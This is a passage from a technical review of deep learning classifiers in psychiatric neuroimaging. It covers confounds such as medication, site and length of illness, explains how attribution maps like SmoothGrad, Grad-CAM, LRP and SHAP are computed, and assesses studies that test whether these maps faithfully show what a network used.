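Antipsychotic drugs seem to change the brain structures that classifiers use. *Brain Structural Effects of Antipsychotic Treatment in Schizophrenia* reports on 26 patients who switched from older antipsychotics to clozapine. Their caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, shrank whether or not they improved. In another study, older drugs had enlarged two neighbouring structures, and switching to olanzapine reversed this. *Subcortical volume reduction and cortical thinning 3 months after switching to clozapine* found that three areas of the cortex had thinned after 12 weeks, with no significant relation to the improvement in symptoms.

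In depression, the effects of medication are hard to separate from those of site. When sites were mixed across training and test data, Belov and colleagues' models distinguished patients on antidepressants from controls with 71.6 percent accuracy, but patients not taking them with only 56.4 percent. The gap nearly disappeared after ComBat (53.4 and 52.9 percent) and on new sites without ComBat (56.0 and 56.4 percent), so it may reflect site differences rather than medication or severity. Medication use also differed by site. In Goya-Maldonado and colleagues' data, 120 of 127 patients at San Raffaele in Milan took antidepressants, and that site supplied no controls, while none of the 77 patients at the University of California, San Francisco took any.

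Length of illness raises a similar problem. Patients with repeated episodes were easier to classify than first-episode patients (64.4 against 55.9 percent), but ComBat reduced both figures to about 52 percent. In schizophrenia, *Neuroimaging in schizophrenia* reports that grey matter loss progresses from early in the illness. Someone who has been ill for twenty years is also older and has probably taken medication for much of that time. A network trained on such patients may learn to recognise these accumulated effects and miss people in a first episode, for whom a diagnostic test would be most useful. Long treatment cannot explain all of the loss, though, because the same review links grey matter loss in people at high risk to the later onset of psychosis.

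Medication makes it harder to draw conclusions about a disorder from a classifier, even a very accurate one. Injection marks could identify people who treat their diabetes with insulin, but they would not explain why the pancreas failed, and someone not yet diagnosed would not have them. Similarly, a network could detect treated schizophrenia from the effects of antipsychotics without having learned anything about what causes the disorder.

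Adjusting for medication dose does not fully remove the confound, because doctors tend to prescribe more to sicker patients, so subtracting the effect of dose also subtracts some of the effect of severity. Comparing medicated and unmedicated patients is better. *Antipsychotic Effects on Cortical Morphology in Schizophrenia and Bipolar Disorders* used this design, with 88 medicated patients, 84 unmedicated patients and 273 controls. But unmedicated patients may have a milder or more recent illness.

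Random assignment avoids that difficulty. *Sustaining remission of psychotic depression* describes a trial in which patients who had recovered from depression with psychosis either continued olanzapine or switched to a placebo, with MRI scans to compare the groups. Researchers could run a trained classifier on scans from such a trial. If its scores fell in patients who stopped the drug and stayed well, but not in those who continued, the classifier would be at least partly detecting the drug.

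## How attribution maps are computed

Researchers who suspect that a classifier relies on the scanner or on medication most often check by computing an attribution map, which shows how important each voxel is to the classifier. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which such maps showed that some networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied on the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart rather than on the lungs. Psychiatric researchers mostly use the maps to look for brain regions involved in a disorder.

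*Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 75 studies, most of them on neurological rather than psychiatric conditions. Fifteen used class activation maps, 14 used methods that alter the input, and 8 used gradients. Two years later, Rahman and colleagues reviewed about 409 studies, 160 of which used Grad-CAM, and found that researchers often choose a method arbitrarily or by rule of thumb. The choice matters because two methods can give opposite results for the same network and scan.

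### Gradients

Let *s*(*x*) be the score for "patient" that a network computes from a scan *x*, before it converts the score into a probability. The gradient method gives voxel *i* the value

*g*ᵢ(*x*) = ∂*s*/∂*x*ᵢ,

which is the rate at which the score changes as the voxel gets brighter. Backpropagation computes this for all voxels in one backward pass, as it does for the weights during training. Many researchers then take the absolute value, so the map no longer distinguishes voxels that raise the score from voxels that lower it.

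A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the scan. For example, a unit might output *f*(*x*) = min(*x*, 1) for positive *x* and 0 otherwise. Its output rises with *x* until *x* reaches 1, then saturates, meaning it stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0 because a slight change in *x* doesn't change the output, even though the output is 1 only because *x* is high.

Input × Gradient multiplies the gradient by the voxel's brightness, giving *x*ᵢ*g*ᵢ(*x*). In a linear model, where *s* is a weighted sum of the voxels plus a constant, the gradient is just the weight and is the same for everyone, so the product is exactly what the voxel adds to this person's score. In a deep network the product has no such simple meaning, and voxels may get high attributions just because they are bright. For the saturated unit the result is 2 × 0 = 0, so the saturation problem remains.

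Gradient maps of deep networks also look like static, since neighbouring voxels of similar brightness can have very different gradients. SmoothGrad reduces this noise by adding random noise to the scan *N* times and averaging the gradients:

(1/*N*) Σₙ *g*ᵢ(*x* + *ε*ₙ),

where each *ε*ₙ comes from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. For the saturated unit, the gradient is 1 if the noise moves *x* to a point between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise. SmoothGrad therefore gives the probability that the noise falls between −2 and −1. With *σ* = 1 that is about 0.14, and with *σ* = 0.5 it is about 0.02.

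### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by comparing the scan with a baseline *x*′, an image that supposedly contains no information, such as an entirely black one. A program creates a series of blends between the baseline and the scan, computes the gradient for each, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between the scan and the baseline. In the limit of many blends, this is

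(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ *g*ᵢ(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) d*α*.

For the saturated unit with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 1. This equals *f*(2) − *f*(0), because the values for all the voxels in a scan always add up to *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′). DeepLIFT, a related method, also divides the difference in output from a baseline among the voxels but needs only one backward pass.

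### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM explains the score in terms of the feature maps of a late convolutional layer instead of the voxels. Let *A*ₖ(*u*) be the value of map *k* at position *u*, and *Z* the number of positions. The method first computes a weight for each map, the average gradient of the score with respect to its values:

*w*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵤ ∂*s*/∂*A*ₖ(*u*).

It then adds up the weighted maps at each position and sets negative totals to zero:

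*M*(*u*) = ReLU(Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(*u*)).

Finally, software stretches *M* to the size of the scan and lays it over the brain in colour.

The CNN described earlier averages the 27 values of each of its final maps, so *w*ₖ is the map's weight in the final layer divided by 27. Researchers invented class activation maps for this special case, and Grad-CAM extends the idea to CNNs with other final layers.

The resulting map has 27 values for 884,736 voxels. Each value covers a block 32 voxels wide, many times the volume of the hippocampus, and the smooth blobs in the published images come from stretching the map to the size of the scan. Using an earlier layer gives more detail, but Munroe and colleagues describe a study of Alzheimer's disease in which the detailed maps mostly followed edges in the image. Some researchers instead multiply Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient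 method that discards negative gradients at every ReLU. This gives much sharper pictures, although tests covered in the next section cast doubt on them. Because Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, the map for "patient" also leaves out any region that counted towards "control".

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, and continues back to the voxels. In the basic rule, a unit *j* with activation *a*ⱼ receives the relevance

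*R*ⱼ = Σₖ (*a*ⱼ*w*ⱼₖ / Σₘ *a*ₘ*w*ₘₖ) *R*ₖ,

where *w*ⱼₖ is the weight from unit *j* to unit *k* in the next layer, and the sum over *m* covers everything that feeds unit *k*, including its bias. Each unit passes on exactly what it received, so the relevance in every layer adds up to the score. Farahani, Fiok and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI*, count this conservation principle among the main differences between LRP and the gradient methods.

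If the hippocampal unit *h*₁ is 3 and the ventricular unit *h*₂ is 1, the layer from the earlier example, which computes 2*h*₁ − *h*₂, receives contributions of 6 and −1 and outputs 5. The basic rule assigns a relevance of 6 to the hippocampus and −1 to the ventricles. A popular alternative, the *α* = 1, *β* = 0 rule, shares relevance only among positive contributions, so it assigns all 5 to the hippocampus and none to the ventricles. The ventricles would therefore appear in one map but not the other, even for the same network and scan.

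Biases can also absorb relevance. A network can build the saturating unit as ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1), which equals 2 − 1 = 1 at *x* = 2. The first ReLU has a relevance of 2 and passes all of it to *x*. The second has a relevance of −1 and an input of 2 − 1 = 1, so it passes 2 × (−1) = −2 to *x* and +1 to its bias. The total for *x* is 0, the same as for Input × Gradient. The two methods agree because, as Rahman and colleagues note, they are equivalent in networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, if LRP uses its basic rule or a close variant.

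### Occlusion and SHAP

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. A program covers a patch *P* of the scan, usually with grey or black, and records how far the score falls:

*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *P* covered).

Occlusion repeats this for every patch. Covering a scan of 96 × 96 × 96 voxels with cubes 8 voxels wide takes 1,728 runs of the network. For the saturated unit, replacing *x* with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives *x* an attribution of 1.

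Covering one patch at a time can miss regions that carry the same information. Suppose the unit receives the sum of two regions' values, each equal to 1. Covering either region reduces the input from 2 to 1 but leaves the output at 1, so both regions get a score of 0 even though the output depends entirely on them. The left and right hippocampus could easily behave this way.

SHAP avoids the problem by considering every combination of regions. It adopts a formula that game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its players. With *d* regions, region *i* receives

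*φ*ᵢ = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum runs over all sets *S* of other regions. The value *v*(*S*) is the network's average output when the regions in *S* have this person's values and the rest have values from a background group of other people. The formula is equivalent to adding the regions one at a time, recording how much the output rises when region *i* is added, and averaging over all possible orders. In the example with two regions and a background of 0, the first region added raises the output by 1 and the second doesn't change it, so each gets 0.5.

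An atlas of 116 regions has about 8 × 10³⁴ possible sets of regions, so software estimates Shapley values from a sample of the sets or with a faster approximation. The method also creates artificial brains, for instance with one person's left hippocampus and another's right. LIME, an older, related method, hides random sets of regions and fits a linear model to the network's outputs.

| Method | Question it answers | Saturated unit at *x* = 2 | Studies using it, of about 409 |
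|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Would making this voxel slightly brighter change the score? | 0 | 18 |
| Input × Gradient | How large is that effect, multiplied by the voxel's brightness? | 0 | – |
| SmoothGrad | How large is that effect on average in noisy copies of the scan? | 0.14 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the difference from the baseline is due to this voxel? | 1 | 35 |
| Grad-CAM | Which places in a late layer raise the score? | – | 160 |
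| LRP, basic rule | What share of the score reaches this voxel, layer by layer? | 0 | 58 |
| Occlusion | How far does the score fall without this patch? | 1 | 50 |
| SHAP | How much does this region add, averaged over all orders? | 1 | 52 |

The counts come from Rahman and colleagues, and a study can appear in more than one row. All the results for the saturated unit are correct. If a patient has lost so much tissue that the network is already certain, losing slightly more would not change the score, but restoring the normal volume would. The gradient is useful for judging how easily noise could disturb the prediction, but finding which abnormality led to it requires a comparison with a normal brain, as in integrated gradients or occlusion. Methods also differ in practice. In a study of brain age that Rahman and colleagues review, the results of SHAP and Grad-CAM were almost uncorrelated.

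### Attention weights

A transformer's attention weights look like an attribution map and need no extra calculation. *Illuminating the Black Box* (Sheu, 2020), a review for psychiatric researchers, treats these weights as an indicator of importance because the network learns which parts of the input to emphasise for each example.

An attention layer multiplies each patch's weight by a value computed from the patch, so a large weight does not guarantee a large effect. For example, a patch with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a patch with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 2 contributes 0.2. After the first layer, each patch's representation already contains information from other patches, so a weight on a frontal patch may partly reflect the temporal lobe. According to Munroe and colleagues, researchers still debate whether to use attention as a measure of importance.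 Some researchers also use "attention map" for a Grad-CAM heatmap, which is calculated differently.

### Choices that change a map of the brain

Computer scientists developed most of these methods for photographs, where a black baseline is a natural choice. In a brain scan, however, black is the brightness of the air around the head, and fluid is nearly as dark in T1-weighted scans, the usual structural type. Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between the scan and the baseline, so with a black baseline a dark voxel gets almost no score, however the network uses it. Such a map could hardly highlight the fluid inside enlarged ventricles, which are one of the best-known findings in schizophrenia.

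In occlusion, a black patch over healthy tissue can look like a fluid-filled gap, so the score may change because the network detects the patch as an abnormality. Munroe and colleagues describe one remedy, the Swap Test, which starts with a reference scan from the other diagnostic group. It replaces one patch at a time with the matching patch from the person's own scan, records the change in output, and averages the changes over several reference scans. Integrated gradients can likewise use an average control brain as the baseline, so the map shows why the person's score differs from that of a typical control. If researchers have already rescaled each voxel to average zero across scans, a baseline of zero is an average brain.

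Smoothing affects which areas stand out. Blurring a noisy map merges scattered voxels into blobs that resemble anatomical regions, and it can erase a thin strip of cortex that mattered. Thresholding determines how many regions remain. A researcher who keeps the top 10 percent of regions will always have some to report, even if the network learned only noise.

Most studies also average their maps over people. In one Alzheimer's study in Rahman and colleagues' survey, some patients' maps centred on the temporal lobe and others' on larger areas of the cortex, and an average would hide this difference. The average also depends on whether the researcher differentiates the score or the probability. The gradient of the probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*) times that of the score. If the gradients of their scores are equal, a patient classified with 99 percent confidence therefore contributes about 1/25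 as much to an average of probability gradients as one classified with 50 percent confidence.

Researchers often summarise a map by atlas region as well, and the ranking of regions depends on whether they sum or average the voxel scores. A region of 20,000 voxels that score 0.001 each has a total of 20, while a hippocampus of 4,000 voxels that score 0.003 each has a total of 12. The larger region therefore ranks first by total, even though the hippocampus has the higher average. In an autism study that Munroe and colleagues cite, the important features also changed with how finely the atlas divided the brain.

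### Maps in studies of schizophrenia and ADHD

The two surveys describe three schizophrenia studies that show how researchers use maps to make claims about the brain. In the first, researchers trained a recurrent network on resting fMRI from a sample of 1,100 people. They reduced each recording to 50 components, which are sets of areas whose signals vary together, and replaced one component at a time with its average over the recording. Replacing the components in the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and the cerebellum changed performance most, so the researchers identified these as the most important features. Using an average signal instead of a blank kept the altered input fairly realistic.

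The second study trained a 3D CNN on maps derived from the fMRI signal's phase data, which researchers usually discard. It used gradients and Grad-CAM, which highlighted regions of the default mode network, a group of areas most active when people rest. The highlighted regions had opposite strengths in a patient and a control. The heatmaps were inconsistent when the input was conventional maps of the signal's magnitude. The researchers checked the regions only against earlier reports.

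The third study pretrained a network on healthy people and then applied integrated gradients, with and without SmoothGrad. It reported changes in sensorimotor areas and in the cerebellum's interactions with other systems, which Rahman and colleagues call a consistent pattern in schizophrenia. Two of the three studies mention the cerebellum. But the studies differed in data, network and attribution method, so neither their agreement nor their disagreement can be traced to the illness.

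In *DuSCN-FusionNet*, Ain, Temizel and Jawed (2026) used structural scans of 78 people with ADHD and 116 controls from Peking University. They divided each brain into 116 regions and built tables of how the regions relate to one another in brightness and in the variation of brightness within each region. A CNN processed these tables, while a second branch of the network received 119 simple measurements, mainly the variation in brightness within each region. Mean balanced accuracy across the ten folds was 80.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points.

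Ain and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the CNN branch, using the best-performing fold. They summed the map's rows and columns to get a score for each region, averaged the scores over people and kept regions above the 90th percentile. This left 12 of the 116 regions, a number set by the cutoff. The most important were the caudate (part of the striatum), the cingulum, the paracentral lobules at the top of the brain and the lowest part of the cerebellar vermis. Ain and colleagues proposed the regions as candidate biomarkers and noted that they match what is known about ADHD.

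The Grad-CAM map covers only part of the network. Accuracy fell to 62.0 percent without the 119 simple measurements, which means much of the performance depended on a branch the map leaves out. The tables it does cover barely differ between people, because each is a weighted sum of a correlation table for the whole training group, with entries of up to 1, and a personal table with typical entries of about 0.01.

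The order in which the atlas lists its regions may also have influenced which ones appeared. In its standard numbering, the six cingulum regions are rows 31 to 36, the paracentral lobules and the caudate are rows 69 to 72, and the last two parts of the vermis are rows 115 and 116. The CNN pools its maps twice, so if each step halves them, as is usual, one value in the final layer covers about four neighbouring rows. The paracentral lobules and the caudate are far apart in the brain but adjacent in the list, so Grad-CAM could have highlighted both because of a signal from only one.

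## Whether attribution maps show what the model used

Ain and colleagues supported their ADHD map by noting that its regions match earlier findings. Researchers often check maps this way, but agreement only makes a map plausible, and premise 3 requires a faithful one. If a classifier recognised patients by the blur from head movement, a faithful map would highlight tissue borders all over the brain, and reviewers would probably distrust it. Researchers who try several methods and publish the map that makes the most anatomical sense may therefore be discarding the faithful ones.

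An implausible map is no easier to interpret than a plausible one. *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps* describes seven networks that distinguished people with schizophrenia from controls with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85. In Grad-CAM maps, some of the networks appeared to rely mainly on areas outside the brain. Those networks may have learned a shortcut, or Grad-CAM may have highlighted the wrong areas. Rerunning the same networks with everything outside the brain blanked out would help to tell which, because the maps would be wrong if accuracy held up.

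### Randomising the weights

If a researcher replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, a map that reflects what the network learned should change completely. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which prompted much of the later work on the faithfulness of attribution maps.

*Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks* (McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues, 2023) reports that Input × Gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM did badly, giving similar maps for trained and random networks. The first two multiply the gradient by the voxel's brightness, or by its difference from a baseline, so the outline of the brain shows through whatever the gradients are. Guided backpropagation tends to redraw the edges in the image. The fine anatomical detail that makes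 guided Grad-CAM attractive therefore comes largely from the scan and reveals little about what the network learned from patients.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. Psychiatric researchers could do the same by assigning the diagnoses at random, training a network until it had memorised them, and computing its maps. If these maps highlighted the same regions as the original ones, the regions would have little to do with the diagnosis. The check requires one extra training run, so even a small study could include it.

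Failing a test of whether attribution maps change with the network's weights is more informative than passing it. Plain Grad-CAM passed, but a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong part of the brain.

### Deleting voxels and retraining

Another test of a map is to delete the voxels it ranks highest and measure how far the classifier's accuracy falls. As with occlusion, though, accuracy may fall because the network reacts to the gaps in the image rather than because it has lost information it was using.

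Remove-and-retrain tests an attribution map by deleting the voxels it ranks highest from every training and test scan, then training a new network on the altered scans. Because the new network was trained on scans with missing voxels, the gaps should not lower its accuracy merely by being unfamiliar. If the map ranked the voxels well, this network should be less accurate than one trained and tested on scans missing the same number of randomly chosen voxels.

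However, the test can penalise a faithful map. Suppose the original network used only the left hippocampus, although the right one carries the same information. A faithful map would highlight the left hippocampus. With the left one deleted from the scans, the new network would learn to use the right one and its accuracy would hardly fall, so the map would get a bad score. If the maps highlight different places in patients and controls, the new network can also infer the diagnosis from the position of the deleted regions.

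Retain-and-retrain reverses the procedure by keeping only the top-ranked data. Redundancy matters less here, since keeping one of two equivalent regions is enough for good accuracy. Rahman's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *Deep Interpretability Methods for Neuroimaging*, applied it to networks that classified schizophrenia, autism and Alzheimer's disease from resting fMRI. Rahman computed maps with integrated gradients, with and without SmoothGrad, and kept the highest-ranked 5 percent of each person's data. Rahman then trained a support vector machine to make the diagnosis from functional connectivity computed on that 5 percent alone. For all three conditions, it did better than an identical classifier given a random 5 percent.

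This is one of the few tests of attribution that include psychiatric diagnoses, and it shows that the maps were not arbitrary. However, the network's prediction influenced which data were kept, so the second classifier may have picked up traces of that prediction from the selection, which a random 5 percent would not contain. The result is also better evidence about the data than about the network, because a second model can make good use of the highlighted data even if the first relied on something else.

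### Networks with a known answer

A more direct test needs a network known to rely on a particular region. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) built such networks using about 45,000 UK Biobank scans.

An example from multiple sclerosis shows why they thought the test necessary. They trained a network to predict age and computed maps for 142 people with the disease and for matched controls. LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation indicated that the areas around the ventricles, which the disease enlarges, contributed more to the predicted age in patients than in controls. That would mean the network mistakes the damage for ageing. SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and Input × Gradient indicated that these areas contributed less, which would mean the network has learned to discount the damage. Saturation might explain SmoothGrad's result, but DeepLIFT avoids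 that problem and also showed a lower contribution.

Researchers can't tell which attribution methods to believe by training a network to predict the volume of the hippocampus and checking whether the maps highlight it, because brain measures vary together. People with large heads have large hippocampi, and older people have smaller hippocampi and larger ventricles. A network could estimate the volume partly from the ventricles, so a map that highlighted them might be correct.

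Siegel and colleagues solved this by changing what the network had to predict, while leaving the scans as they were. They chose ten measures, including the volume of the hippocampus, the brightness of the putamen (a structure deep in the brain) and the thickness of part of the insula (a fold of cortex hidden beneath the temples). For each one they collected other measures of the same brains, 99 for targets below the cortex and 444 for cortical targets, and left out any that described the target structure itself. Principal component analysis reduced these to components, combinations of measures that capture as much as possible of how people differ. The first components reflect broad differences such as brain size. The researchers then predicted the target *y* from the first *K* components *c*₁, …, *c*_K by linear regression and kept the remainder:

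corrected target = *y* − (*b*₀ + *b*₁*c*₁ + … + *b*_K*c*_K).

For the hippocampus, the remainder is how much larger or smaller it is than expected from the rest of the brain. They chose *K* by eye, adding components until the voxels that correlated with the target clustered around the right structure. *K* ranged from 15 for the brain stem to 425 for the area of the gyrus rectus, a strip of cortex on the underside of the frontal lobe. Before the correction, 11 percent of the voxels that correlated significantly with hippocampal volume lay in or near the hippocampus, compared with 90 percent afterwards. For the thickness measures, the figure after correction was only 52 to 60 percent.

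To check the result, they trained networks on scans with the target region blanked out. A network explained 72 percent of the variance in corrected hippocampal volume from the full scan, but only 4 percent without the hippocampus. For eight of the other nine targets, networks explained between 0 and 3 percent without the region. The exception was the brain stem, where a network still explained 31 percent, so the "known" answer for that target is not reliable.

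The paper gives the blanked margin around each region as 20 millimetres in one place and 2 millimetres in another, so it is unclear how precisely this check locates the information. If the margin was 20 millimetres, the check shows only that the information lies within two centimetres of the target, an area that would include much more than the hippocampus.

Predicting one region is simpler than detecting a disorder, so Siegel and colleagues added three harder stages. In the second stage, they invented two diseases. A person had the first disease if their corrected gyrus rectus area was in the top 40 percent and their corrected caudate volume was in the bottom 40 percent. They left out people near the middle on either measure, which gave 7,407 "patients" and 21,839 "controls". The network was 83 percent accurate, compared with 75 percent for calling everybody healthy. The second disease combined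 the hippocampus with the postcentral gyrus, a strip of cortex that processes touch, and the network was 80 percent accurate.

The third stage used white matter hyperintensities, small bright spots that accumulate with age and vascular disease. A network predicted their total volume, and an automatic outline of each person's spots served as the correct answer. In the fourth and last stage, networks predicted age, and the researchers compared the maps with 17 regions that earlier research had linked to ageing. This stage tests only whether the maps are plausible, because nobody knows which regions a network uses to predict age.

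### Which methods found the target

Siegel and colleagues used each method to explain 3D ResNet-50 networks and scored the maps in three ways. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of a map's total importance that falls inside the target region. The true positive rate is the share of people for whom the target was among the three highest-ranking regions. With about 100 regions, the rate from random ranking would be about 3 percent. The false positive rate is the share of people whose maps gave high importance to places more than two centimetres from the target.

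The table shows results for eight of the ten targets, in percent. LRP has a range because the researchers tested four sets of propagation rules.

| Target | Grad-CAM: target found | SmoothGrad: target found | LRP: false positives | SmoothGrad: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 71 | 99 | 11–45 | 1 |
| Putamen, brightness | 0 | 99 | 26–48 | 1 |
| Caudate, volume | 84 | 100 | 29–59 | 0 |
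| Hippocampus, volume | 6 | 99 | 41–72 | 0 |
| Insula, thickness | 0 | 99 | 86–99 | 4 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14 | 100 | 63–86 | 22 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 68 | 99 | 23–35 | 5 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 61 | 99 | 8–22 | 2 |

Grad-CAM found the target 38 percent of the time on average, but its accuracy varied erratically between regions. It located the caudate in 84 percent of people but almost never located the neighbouring putamen. Coarse resolution cannot fully explain these poor results, because maps from earlier, finer layers did no better overall. One layer earlier, Grad-CAM found the hippocampus in 65 percent of people but the caudate in only 8 percent.

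LRP's maps look sharper but often highlight the wrong places. Averaged over targets and rule sets, 47 percent of LRP maps gave high importance to a distant region, compared with 4 percent of SmoothGrad maps. For a network trained on the hippocampus, between 41 and 72 percent of LRP maps did so. A psychiatric researcher looking at such a map would probably report a distributed network of abnormal regions.

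SmoothGrad also did significantly better than Grad-CAM and all the LRP variants on relevance mass accuracy, and it was the best method for locating white matter spots in individual people. The pattern was the same with DenseNet-121, another CNN, in place of ResNet-50. Input × Gradient and DeepLIFT were reliable too. Siegel and colleagues prefer SmoothGrad because it needs no baseline, and there is no obvious "neutral" brain to use as one.

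The scores assume that anything highlighted outside the target is a mistake, which is not quite right. A network has to use the rest of the brain to judge whether a hippocampus is large for its brain, and a faithful map could show this. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that such regions may act as suppressors, but reply that in medicine a map should give priority to regions directly related to the target. That is reasonable, but it is a different requirement from faithfulness. Blanking the target doesn't settle this either, because the rest of the brain can be useless alone and still help a network interpret the hippocampus. The use of context explains some highlights outside the target more convincingly than it explains a false positive rate near 100 percent, particularly when SmoothGrad produced so few false positives on the same networks.

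The ranking reversed when Siegel and colleagues tested the same methods on photographs. They applied them to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared the maps with outlines of the objects in 7,769 pictures. LRP and Grad-CAM scored well, and SmoothGrad scored worse. The researchers conclude that methods developed for photographs transfer poorly to brain scans, where the relevant features are often faint and have no sharp outline.

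The reversal has another possible explanation. The outlines show where the object is, but the network may have recognised a boat partly by the water around it. A method that neatly outlines objects will score well on photographs whether or not it shows what the network used. Researchers initially chose LRP's rules largely by how the maps looked, so its success on photographs may partly reflect how plausible its maps look.

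### The case for layer-wise relevance propagation

In Siegel and colleagues' study, LRP failed with the composite rule sets that are standard for photographs, which use different rules in different layers. LRP's basic rule is equivalent to Input × Gradient in these networks, and Input × Gradient did well. The researchers suggest that some composite rules may pull relevance towards strong contrasts, such as the border between fluid and tissue. The rules may also discard or play down evidence that lowers a prediction, which matters more when the output is a quantity than the name of an object. Extremely bright or dark voxels may add to the problem. The study did not separate these explanations.

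The best evidence for LRP on brain scans comes from *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* (Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used sets of 3D CNNs that predict age from structural scans, with an average error of about four years, and applied LRP to 1,855 people aged 18 to 82 from a population study in Leipzig. Positive relevance meant evidence that the person was older than average. For each brain region, they correlated the summed relevance with a conventional measurement of that region.

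Relevance correlated with known signs of ageing. The strongest correlation was with the volume of the right lateral ventricle (*r* = 0.69), so people with larger ventricles tended to have more relevance there. Thinner cortex was associated with higher relevance in 42 of 68 cortical areas (average correlation −0.20). Among the tissue volumes, the cerebellum had the strongest correlation (−0.52). Relevance was also higher where the white matter was less orderly.

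However, LRP could have produced much of this without being faithful. Hofmann and colleagues set the network's output to start from the sample's average age, about 57, so the relevance in a map adds up to the difference between the predicted age and 57. That is roughly +20 for someone whose predicted age is 77 and −20 for someone whose predicted age is 37. If LRP always assigned 5 percent of the total to the ventricles, whatever the network did, the older person would get +1 there and the younger person −1. Older people have larger ventricles, so relevance would correlate positively with ventricular volume. They also have thinner cortex, so the correlation with thickness would be negative. The correlations that Hofmann and colleagues report have the same signs and do not adjust for age.

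A bias towards edges could then make the ventricular correlation even stronger. The fluid in the ventricles is almost black in these scans, and a voxel with a value of zero gets no relevance, so most of the ventricles' relevance should lie along their border with brighter tissue. If two ventricles have the same shape but one has twice the volume, its surface is 59 percent larger, so a method that favors sharp borders would give it a larger share of the relevance. Hofmann and colleagues used a preset that applies the *α* = 1, *β* = 0 rule to the convolutional layers, which is close to one of the rule sets that produced many false positives for Siegel and colleagues.

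This doesn't prove that the correlation is an artefact, since ventricles do expand with age and we would expect a good age network to use them. The cerebellum result is some evidence for LRP. Earlier studies had found that the volume of the cerebellum follows age less closely than that of the hippocampus, so we would not expect the cerebellum to show the stronger correlation if the correlations only reflected age. However, Hofmann and colleagues note that the software may measure the cerebellum poorly.

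They also compared locations within the same person, which avoids the problem of age. In earlier work, they had found higher relevance in white matter hyperintensities than elsewhere. Perivascular spaces, tiny fluid-filled channels around blood vessels that also become more common with age, showed no consistent effect, so LRP did not highlight every sign of ageing. But hyperintensities are bright against a darker background, while perivascular spaces are small and faint, so a method that responded only to contrast might have given the same result.

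Hofmann and colleagues warn that even untrained networks can respond to strong contrasts. They averaged over many people to reduce noise, but averaging cannot remove a bias that affects everyone's map in the same way. Repeating the analysis with random weights would show how much of the 0.69 depends on training. Another useful check would be to correlate volume with the ventricles' share of the relevance among people of the same predicted age.

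### Maps that follow the image

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, directly tested the effect of conspicuous features using photographs of cats and dogs. They added a translucent watermark to some of 9,600 images and trained CNNs under three conditions. In the confounded condition, 80 percent of dog images and 20 percent of cat images had the watermark, so it was a useful shortcut. In the balanced condition, half of each had it, so it carried no information about the animal. In the third condition, no training image had it.

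The networks in the confounded condition relied on the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on new images with the same imbalance but fell to 0.79 when cats and dogs had the watermark equally often. The balanced networks had an AUC of about 0.89 on both sets of images. A faithful map should therefore give the watermark much more importance in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones.

Clark and colleagues applied integrated gradients, a version of SHAP, two versions of LRP, and deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation). They measured the average importance of the pixels in the watermarked area relative to the whole image. This ratio was about 1 for images without a watermark and about 2 for images with one, however they had trained the network. The presence of a watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while the difference between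 confounded and balanced training explained only 2 to 3 percent. A simple edge-detection filter, which used no network, produced similar maps.

They then reversed the colour coding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures contained the same information and the networks classified them equally well. But SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark, and integrated gradients did so for two of the three groups of networks. These methods evidently responded to the size of the numbers. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave the watermarked area more importance, which suggests that they respond to the watermark's edges.

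Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps depend mostly on the test image and hardly on what the network learned. That may be too strong. Balanced networks may need to detect the watermark to subtract it from the animal underneath, so some of the importance the maps assign to it could be faithful. The maps assigned it the most importance in networks trained without watermarks, but it did affect those networks' predictions, since their AUC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 when half the images had one. The study also measured only the watermark's importance, so the animals may have received as much or more.

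The experiment did not include SmoothGrad, which does not multiply by the pixel's value and so is less likely to favour bright areas. Siegel and colleagues' results are evidence that its maps do depend on training. When they gave the same kind of scan to networks trained on different targets, SmoothGrad highlighted the caudate for the caudate network and the putamen for the putamen network. A method that only outlined the conspicuous parts of a brain would have highlighted the same regions for both.

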